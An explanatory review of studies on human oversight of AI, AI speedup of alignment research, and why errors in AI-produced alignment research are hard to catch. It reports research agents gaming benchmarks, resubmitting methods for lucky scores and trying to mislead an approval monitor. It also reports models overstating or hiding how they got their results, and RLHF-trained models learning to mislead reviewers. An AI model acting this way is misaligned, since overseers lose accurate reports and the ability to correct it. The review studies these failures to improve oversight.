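In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether Jain's approach works beyond fact-checking. They assembled 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception, and collected answers from GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people. They left out one set of 300 questions on which the model was almost perfect. On the 952 questions they kept for testing, the model scored 68.9% and the majority human answer scored 49.9%.

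Routing raised accuracy to 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points above the model alone. That is a gain of about four questions out of 952, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance.

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Adding the model's lead in accuracy to that figure shows that the model must have been right and people wrong on about 28%. A router that always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored about 78%, so better routing could have gained about another nine points. However, the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions people should answer. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

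Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on questions where the model had low confidence. In "top-2" assistance, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test. Accuracy improved by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller improvement could easily be chance. People mostly adopted good suggestions and did not become clearly better at rejecting bad ones.

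The other kind of help was to split each question into smaller ones, about nine on average. The model answered those it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the model combined the answers. This appeared to help with factual searches and long documents, although the results for individual tasks are based on few questions. It didn't improve deception detection.

It failed on deception because the model broke the task into questions about the conversation's topic rather than about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Given a conversation in which an assistant discussed gardening while possibly pursuing a hidden aim, the model produced questions only about the gardening advice. Deception may also be visible only in the whole conversation, because each statement can be true even when the statements together steer the user towards something harmful.

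Splitting up a review of an alignment experiment has the same risk. One person could check the code, another the data and a third the statistics, and each could approve their part without anyone asking whether the benchmark measured honesty. If a model does the splitting, how it divides the review also determines which questions people consider.

### How accuracy can rise while oversight gets worse

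In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) chose questions on which both people and models had plenty of room to improve. Their 3,957 items covered areas such as deception, unsafe actions by agents, bias and factual accuracy. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters and used the most common answer among three raters as the human verdict.

Unaided people scored 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so perfectly routing each item to one or the other would have scored 78.0%. A person and a model also made a better pair than two models, with an error correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini.

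The researchers tried two kinds of help. One showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, with reasons but no confidence scores. The other used Gemini to split a task into parts, fill in the parts it was confident about and leave the rest to the rater. Raters' overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided tasks. But on items Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% unaided to 20.6% with its candidate answers. On items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% unaided to 21.8% with the divided tasks.

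The next table converts the Gemini results into approximate numbers of right answers per 1,000 items.

| | People unaided | People with help |
|---|---|---|
| Right where Gemini was right (634 items) | 493 | 565 |
| Right where Gemini was wrong (366 items) | 132 | 80 |
| Total right | 625 | 645 |

With help, people got 20 more answers right, so the help worked by the usual measure. But a company that uses people to oversee Gemini already has Gemini's answers, so it could get the 72 extra right answers in the top row from Gemini alone. It needs people for the 366 items in the second row, which Gemini got wrong, and people corrected 52 fewer of those with help. Even a perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either Gemini or the person has it, would score only about 71% with help, down from 77% without it.

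Raters who copied Gemini every time would score 63.4%, higher than the 62.5% raters scored unaided, but they would catch none of Gemini's errors. Overall human accuracy is therefore a misleading measure of oversight, and a better one is how often people are right when the AI is wrong.

When judging agents' plans, raters recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe ones without help, 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the divided tasks. The help made them better at recognising safe plans, but that is a bad trade-off if a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm.

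Few raters used the alternatives they were offered. In a test of lie detection, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer Sonnet ranked highest, so they can't have been deferring to its first choice. Perhaps Sonnet gave more persuasive reasons for the wrong answer, or the raters independently found it plausible. On a large set of questions about culture, Gemini had filled in 96% of the parts before the rater saw them, so people mostly reviewed its work.

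These comparisons between aided and unaided people are observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the changes. The advice also sometimes differed from the answer the researchers used to decide whether a model was right. On two sets of questions, for example, the model could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people. One was a set of factual questions, on which accuracy fell by 26.3 points with the candidate answers. The results are a strong warning about assistance, but they don't show how much of the decline it caused.

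Routing didn't recover the lost corrections. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Confidence again separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for the level of agreement among human raters.

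### Why the studies disagree

The next table compares the main results. The third column covers people who worked without AI help, and the last column gives each study's best result relevant to complementarity.

| Study | Task | People | AI | Human and AI combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Fact-checking | 80.6% | 87.7% | 91.3%, routing with evidence |
| *Confirmation bias*, study 1 | Medicine, law, Lojban | 55% | 75% | 73%, conversation after reading both arguments |
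| *Confirmation bias*, study 2 | The same, with web research | 73% | 75% | 74%, research after seeing the AI's answer |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight data sets | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3%, routing |
| Shi and colleagues | Eight data sets | 62.5% | 65.3% | 0.3 points below the better party, average of best routers |

The model's lead over people explains some of the differences. GPT-5-mini was 19 points ahead in Xu and colleagues' study, which left people few errors to correct. Jain's AI was only about 7 points ahead. But a small lead wasn't enough in Shi and colleagues' study, where routing failed even though Sonnet was less than 3 points ahead of the people.

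Jain and colleagues succeeded partly because their AI's confidence was informative. They had one task, with 50 search-based attempts at each sentence. When those attempts disagreed, the AI's accuracy fell much more than people's did. Xu's and Shi's routers had to work across many kinds of task, where the same confidence score could mean different things. A laboratory might therefore do better to build and test a router for one kind of review, such as finding bugs in training code, than to use one confidence threshold for every kind of review.

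Tasks also differ in whether people can find evidence that doesn't depend on the model. A fact-checker can read a web page, but a person looking for deception often has only the transcript and may not know what evidence would settle the question. People could in principle look up surgical procedures or Lojban grammar, but Recchia and colleagues' participants had trouble knowing what to look for.

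The form of help matters too. In Jain's experiments, evidence without a verdict was the only help that improved accuracy where the AI was right without lowering it where the AI was wrong. Xu's and Shi's participants received mostly proposed answers. Nobody has shown that evidence alone would work on their tasks, but it would be sensible to try next. A model helping to review an experiment could show the training log, the result of a failed test or the lines of code that compute the score, and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. The model would still choose what to show, so a deceptive one could leave out the most important evidence.

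The studies are less independent than they appear in the table. Rishub Jain was the lead researcher on three of the four projects, and the later ones adapted methods from the earlier ones. The models also differ greatly in age. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro make mistakes that current models don't, so the exact accuracy figures are a poor guide to what a laboratory would see today.

### Paid raters and alignment researchers

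The people in these four projects were paid online workers, not alignment researchers. Most had no special training in the subjects they judged and spent minutes on each question. Xu and colleagues think the results could be very different with experts, particularly on questions that require specialist knowledge.

An alignment researcher reviewing an experiment would know more about what could go wrong, and would probably correct more of the model's errors. But experts can still misuse advice, as professional radiologists did in the chest X-ray study. They may also benefit less from help that suits beginners, just as Jain's raters benefited less after practice.

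Laboratories could measure this by giving their own researchers experiment reports with planted flaws and randomly assigning each researcher to review them unaided, with an AI's evidence, or with its evidence and verdict. The reports would have to include some flaws that the AI misses and some sound work that it wrongly criticises. Otherwise the experiment could show only whether researchers follow good advice. The laboratories would then compare how accurately each group judged the work that the AI got wrong and how long the reviews took, and repeat the comparison as the staff gained experience or the model changed.

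## How much AI speeds up alignment research and what the human adds

Laboratories want AI to make alignment research faster as well as more accurate. How much faster the research can go depends largely on the parts that AI doesn't speed up.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose an alignment project takes 100 days. Coding and running experiments take 80 of them, and choosing the question, designing the test and interpreting the results take the other 20. If agents do the coding and experiments ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, a speedup of about 3.6 times. If someone then spends 10 days checking the agents' work, the project takes 38 days, and the speedup falls to about 2.6 times.

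In general,

speedup = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s* + *v*)

where *f* is the share of the original time that AI takes over, *s* is how many times faster AI does that part, and *v* is the time spent checking, as a share of the original time. Without *v*, this is what computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

Faster agents soon stop making much difference. If they finished their part instantly, the project would still take 30 days, a speedup of 3.3. Halving the checking time with today's agents would give a speedup of 3.0, more than half the improvement that instant agents would bring.

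A researcher can partly get around the limit by running several projects at once. Each project in the example needs 30 days of human attention, so a person who never had to wait for agents could finish about 3.3 of them in the original 100 days. This assumes that switching between projects takes no time or effort and that people check as carefully as before, which the research on monitoring gives reason to doubt.

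### Measured speed and perceived speed

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In METR's 2025 trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

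| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates is clearly different from zero, but Becker and colleagues think both understate the benefit of AI. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who joined could hold back the tasks they most wanted it for. If a developer's tasks were equally long, and AI cut the time for half of them by 60% and did nothing for the rest, the average saving would be 30%. But the measured saving would be zero if the developer submitted only the tasks that AI didn't speed up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure the time spent by people who ran several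 agents at once.

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave every participant an AI model, which avoided the problem of people refusing to work without one. It randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8x speedup. This compares two models on a task with a clear score, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

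### What the laboratories' figures measure

Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that Claude led about 26% of its research and development measures share of work, not speedup. Claude models produced it by rating tasks on Epoch AI's scale. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, the work overall would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher because Claude also did large parts of most other tasks, or lower if people spent a long time checking its work.

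Other figures come from asking staff. In a LessWrong post, wunan reports that heavy users at Anthropic estimated their speedup from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, at a median of 2x and a mean above 3x, but doubts that the real speedup was that large. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged it weak evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR studies had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

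Code output is also an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up research. A commenter on Kwa's post about Anthropic's code output considered a team that spends half its time on work other than coding. If AI can't speed up that half, and the team writes only code it needs, its code output can't more than double. A larger increase would mean one of these assumptions is wrong. For example, the team may be testing many more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

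METR tried to measure the result of the research instead. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. On an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimates that progress has become 1.9 times as fast as before (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

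*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in an August report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Outsiders can't check this central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR used the private version of the report to calculate 1.97 for one indicator.

A doubling of progress would imply a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of the growth, and growth in computing power stayed the same, algorithmic progress would have to triple to double the total (from 1 + 1 to 3 + 1). Finding better algorithms also takes both labour and computing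 power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computing power)

Researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple progress without more experiments. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, which rises to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

The answer depends heavily on METR's estimate of overall progress. If overall progress is only 1.4 times faster, the same calculation makes algorithmic progress 1.8 times faster and gives a labour speedup of about 3 times. The staff reports are too uncertain to settle which estimate is right, given how wrong the developers were in 2025.

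These figures are all about making models more capable, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for alignment research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through. Alignment researchers also need computing power for experiments, so speeding up their labour tenfold would not make their field progress ten times as fast either.

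### Agents against researchers on ten alignment failures

The best direct evidence on alignment research comes from Chen and colleagues, whose deception project was one of ten. The other nine failures were:

- sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief)
- jailbreaks
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing)
- power seeking
- hallucination
- social bias
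- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants)
- concealing uncertainty

In every project, the agents followed the same loop they used for deception, starting each attempt in a fresh session. They posted results and code to a shared forum so each could build on the others' work.

The repairs generalised beyond the benchmarks the agents were optimising. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri's simulated conversations, they reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison.

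Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with people. They recruited 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in technical AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. They could use AI assistants to search the literature and write, but the concept had to be their own. Chen's team implemented each idea faithfully and trained a model on it three times.

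The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of them, however, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways, both of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted ideas without seeing a score, while the agents could learn from each failed attempt and try again. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores with random noise of 2 points (standard deviation), the top score would be about 5 points above that method's true value. With four human ideas, roughly the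 number submitted per failure, the top score would be about 2 points too high.

The hidden benchmark and the Petri audits make it unlikely that luck explains the repairs. But they don't show how researchers would have done with the same 150 attempts, and Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading laboratories might have had stronger ideas. The result is stronger evidence that agents can cheaply search through many plausible methods than that their ideas are better than people's.

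The agents also sometimes cheated. Of 1,601 trajectories, the records of what the agents did for each method, 39 (2.4%) contained confirmed cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In 10, it built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in 8, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some trajectories fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result.

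In the test closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 repairs on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. The best repair used only about 2,400 training examples and reached a Petri alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65% may be a little too high because Petri also guided the search, and the score covers only the ten failures.

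Agents had an even larger advantage in an earlier study, but their results transferred less well. Wen and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model under a weak model's supervision, using the 0-to-1 score described earlier. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 combined hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives the cost as about $18,000.

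The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly optimising for the test. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. The best method worked on both mathematics and coding problems, but the other worked only on mathematics. When they applied a leading method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, performance improved by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they adapted the method poorly, but on this evidence the 0.97 figure overstates how useful the agents' discoveries were in practice.

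### Do agents need a person's direction?

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a researcher's idea makes a good starting point. They launched 30 runs that each began with one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given an idea had to implement it first, but could later drop it for something better. The two sets of runs reached similar scores. Giving five agents in a team five different human ideas didn't help either.

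Agents in both sets of runs still had human research to draw on, since they began with a survey of published work, nearly all of it presumably by people. In a separate test on sycophancy, removing the survey cut the agents' score from 29.4% to 20.7%, although each version was run only once. One more idea from a researcher may add little once an agent has read the field's existing ideas.

Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that giving agents direction did help. On one team of nine, each agent received a different broad direction, while another team chose its own. The directed team improved faster and finished with a better score. The agents on the other team soon settled on a few approaches, such as having a model train on its own answers.

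The difference may come from how specific the directions were. Wen's agents could develop their own ideas within a broad area, while Chen's had to start from a particular method. In Wen's early tests, agents also did much worse when they had to choose from specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance, many of which sounded sensible but failed in practice. But Chen's agents also used a newer model and had the literature survey, either of which could have made direction less necessary.

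More variety isn't always better. Chen's agents also converged, with 98% of their sycophancy methods using essentially the same approach, yet their scores kept rising. When the researchers required agents to submit only methods that a model judged novel, the new methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

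People did more in Wen's study than propose directions, which *Import AI* (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes as their only meaningful role. They also chose the problem, built the tests, removed patterns that agents could exploit, and discovered that agents were still exploiting others. On the mathematics problems, for example, agents could score well without the weak model's supervision by picking the most common answer, which was often correct. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks the agents found.

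Chen's project also depended on people to choose the failures and the benchmarks, and their choices affected the results. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, their gains did not carry over to new tests. Someone has to decide what counts as a better method before an unguided agent can beat a researcher's method in six hours.

### Research without a ready-made score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions without supplying a score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from what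 a model for tables was built to handle.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that beat researchers' ideas in Chen's experiments. They had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra money for computing. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Of the eleven collaborators who had predicted the outcome, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

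The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses much like the authors' own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and poorly chosen tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents couldn't make good use of them. The reviews listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The AI reviewers may also have been less perceptive than this suggests, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally accurate.

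Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented results, but the agents' conclusions went further than their evidence. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could help, which the expert called "a huge leap".

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But a repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software produced nearly all the same failures.

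In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent something as good as a recent human discovery, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the paper describing the technique. Each got 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to beat.

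GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of the human method's gain, and only 15% after accounting for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier work. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Newer models had probably seen the paper in training, and GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the technique from memory. They still fell short of the human method, so generating the idea was only part of the difficulty.

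The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention it at all. Both models also described their methods as new when their reasoning showed they had borrowed them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such work carefully.

This makes the checking term in the speedup formula larger than it looks. If a report takes one day to check and one report in ten holds up, a laboratory spends ten days of checking on each useful result. (The next section covers errors that checking fails to find.)

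Owen and Bye's agents failed even though their tasks had a score, so a score alone doesn't ensure success. They had to beat a strong method and match a published discovery, while Chen's agents had to improve an untrained small model and beat ideas that nobody had been able to refine. Chen's agents could also test an idea in about half an hour. A clear score may help most when good solutions are fairly common and each attempt is quick.

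### The case for steering models closely

An older proposal would keep people much more involved. In the essay *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees and a writer known as janus argued that alignment researchers should use language models to extend their own thinking instead of handing work to autonomous agents. A language model can produce many varied continuations of a text, but it tends to lose track of a long-term aim. A person can supply the aim and choose among the continuations. Loom, a tool for this, displays the continuations as a tree, so the writer can follow one branch, then go back and try another.

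Part of the essay's argument was that giving models their own goals and more independence was itself dangerous, and that researchers could benefit from the models' abilities while keeping the decisions to themselves. The essay also expressed the hope that people who worked this way would develop a better feel for how models behave.

The essay predates agents that can work alone for days, and some of it is out of date. A coding project no longer needs a person to keep it coherent, as Kirgis's agents showed. Close steering also limits how much AI can speed up research. If a researcher has to attend to half of the original work, the project can never go more than twice as fast, however good the model is. Wen and colleagues also found that agents did worse when people made them follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a quick, small test before committing to an idea.

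However, none of these experiments tested the approach *Cyborgism* recommends, in which a researcher working with Loom reacts to what the model has just produced instead of following a fixed sequence. The researchers in Chen's study wrote down an idea and then had no further say. Kirgis's agents failed at the decisions that *Cyborgism* assigns to people, such as when to go back and which criticism to take seriously. An experienced researcher checking in once a day might have stopped an agent from abandoning its best hypothesis after one weak test.

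We don't know whether that would have worked. A proper test would give the same open-ended question to agents working alone, agents with a researcher who intervenes at a few set points, and agents with a researcher who steers throughout. It would measure the researcher's hours as well as the quality of the papers. For current models, the most plausible version of cyborgism is for a human to steer occasionally, at the decisions that agents handle badly, though judging by chess, even this advantage may not last.

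The safety argument doesn't depend on speed. A laboratory could reasonably accept slower research to keep important decisions with people, but it should then judge the arrangement by how well those people make the decisions.

### Which stages still gain from a person

Close human involvement now adds little to coding, running experiments and searching the literature, though people still have to provide computing power and fix an occasional fault in the surrounding software. It also adds little to choosing the next method to try when there is a trusted score and each attempt takes little time and computing power, although giving a team of agents a few broad directions may stop them from all doing the same thing.

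In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly chose its own research question and took it through to a finished paper. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low and judged them good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop but not for a main conference. A human instruction of one or two sentences set the research area, and it changed what kind of work the agent did.

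Human expertise can also be easy to overlook. METR's note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) cites Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis. A staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR points out that discoveries made with such generic prompts may still depend on experts who chose the problems, helped train the model or verified the solutions. Choosing the problem is harder to leave to others in alignment, because nobody has defined a safe model as precisely as mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis.

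People may add the most by designing evaluations, which Wen and colleagues called the new bottleneck. METR tested models on this task in the work behind Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's researchers scored the new AI evaluations that the models designed and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, a skill close to what the more conceptual parts of alignment research require.

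People also still seem to be needed to decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion and whether to abandon an approach. The evidence for this is mostly that agents make these decisions badly alone. Experiments on assisted oversight show that it doesn't follow that a person working with an agent makes them well.

These limits may shift quickly, because most of the agents in these studies ran on models that newer ones had replaced by November 2026. That month, though, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two leading ones, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

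Some of the stages that need people also take more of their time than others. If a researcher spends 80 hours building a good benchmark and agents then test 150 methods on it, the human work comes to about half an hour per method. With an open-ended question, someone has to judge each answer separately, so testing more answers doesn't reduce the human time spent on each. AI will therefore probably speed up work on well-understood failures much more than work on problems such as scheming, for which nobody has a reliable test.

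## Why errors in AI-produced alignment research may be harder to catch

When no reliable test exists, as with scheming, a lab has to rely on people to judge its AI agents' work. Most of the evidence on how well people judge a machine's work comes from aviation and medicine, which differ from alignment research in ways that affect how easily people catch errors.

### Where the comparison with cockpits and clinics fails

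| Feature | Aviation and medicine | Alignment research | Effect on missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes | Usually, in time | For failures with good benchmarks, but not for scheming | More |
| Quick feedback | Seconds to a few years | Often within hours for an experiment, possibly never for a release decision | Fewer in experiments, more in release decisions |
| A tool that stays the same | Mostly, with occasional upgrades | No, laboratories replace models several times a year | Could go either way |
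| Errors unrelated to the reviewer's weaknesses | Partly | Partly, but training may change this | Little so far |
| A tool not trained to win approval | Yes | Often not | More |

The lack of known outcomes probably matters most. A screening programme can decide which mammograms need less attention because it eventually learns who had cancer. If a model passes every test and is released, its developers may never learn whether it was scheming. Reviewers then can't find out which kinds of argument they are too quick to accept.

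Researchers can check a single experiment more easily than doctors can check a single treatment. They can rerun the experiment with a different random seed and compare the results, while a doctor can't return a patient to the same condition and treat them again.

When models change often, a reviewer's knowledge of their weaknesses goes out of date. But people in the 1993 flight experiment watched the program much more closely when its reliability kept changing. New models could keep reviewers alert in the same way, but only if they see some of the failures.

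Language models don't yet seem to share an unusual number of errors with people. In Shi and colleagues' study, a model's errors overlapped more with another model's than with people's.

The last row of the table is the biggest difference from the older research. Developers train language models on human ratings, but they don't train autopilots on how convincing pilots find them. The studies of pilots and radiologists therefore can't show what happens when a tool gets better at looking right.

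### How honest work could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a laboratory could release a dangerous model even if its AI agents made only unintentional mistakes. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps write the safety assessment for the next.

Their argument starts from the claim that these assessments depend on hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to supervise. People can't say exactly what makes something look like a bus, but they agree about which pictures show one. It is much harder to judge what we can learn about a far more capable model from an experiment on a small one deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts may disagree about this, or agree and be wrong, as most 19th-century physicists were in believing that light travelled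 through a medium called the aether.

When a task is hard to supervise, human ratings measure whether the work looks right, so training a model on those ratings doesn't remove the errors that people tend to miss.

Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer might never think to look at file names. Once somebody notices the problem, a short script can check for it, so this premise matters most for mistakes nobody has discovered yet.

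Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In the power-seeking runs of Chen and colleagues' project, 95% of the agents' methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. But the agents had read the same survey and each other's results, so their shared weights may not be the cause of this similarity.

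Finally, there may be no safe way to learn from a wrong release decision. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, compares this to drug testing. A petri dish test is safe but may not predict what the drug does in patients, and the more informative test of giving it to patients could kill them. Developers who want an AI that makes money can test it in intermediate steps, letting it trade with pretend money, then with real money, and then run a company. Griffin doubts that alignment has similar steps, because the most direct test of a superintelligent system is to release it.

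Bowkis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In an output-level failure, a single piece of research is wrong and nobody notices. For example, a test meant to measure honesty might instead measure whether the model recognises tests. In an aggregation-level failure, every piece of research is correct within its stated uncertainty, but the safety assessment combines the results badly.

They add that agents will produce more research than people can review without hurrying, and that some future solutions may rest on arguments nobody can follow. The second point is speculative, but the first already applies to Chen's project.

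### What training for approval does to errors

Training an agent on reviewers' ratings can make its errors harder to catch even while it improves the work. Suppose the agent's reports contain 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 74 and miss 26. If training removes exactly the kinds of error they caught, 26 remain, 8 obvious and 18 subtle. At the same rates, reviewers now catch about 9 of the 26 and miss about 17.

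The number of errors reviewers miss has fallen by 35%, but the number they catch has fallen by 88%, so a laboratory that judges the improvement by the errors its reviewers catch will greatly overestimate it.

The example assumes that training only removes errors. Training would do more harm if it also taught models to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model to score well with a second model that imitates human ratings. The researchers used RLHF to train a small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They also trained a model to write programs, rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests, because people mostly check programs with simple tests.

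Training barely changed how often either model was right, but reviewers accepted more of the wrong answers. With three minutes for each answer about a story, they accepted 65.1% of the wrong ones after one version of the training, up from 41.0% before. With ten minutes for each program, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The story model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the reviewers' own tests despite being wrong.

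The story results are weaker than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the model received extracts so short during training that at least 86% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model received none of the story. When they gave both models enough of the story, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human reviewers, so they can't say whether people would still have been misled. They accept that training on feedback can in general reward models for misleading people.

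These flaws mean the 2024 figures are a poor estimate of what ordinary training does. They also make the experiment resemble a hard-to-supervise task. The model had little chance of finding the right answer, and the source of the reward couldn't recognise it, so the model could only learn to sound right. In the corrected version, the model could find the right answer, and it learned to be right more often.

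Later studies support the general concern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased all four kinds of misleading language it measured, including unverified claims. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which human preference data lead a model towards uncritical agreement.

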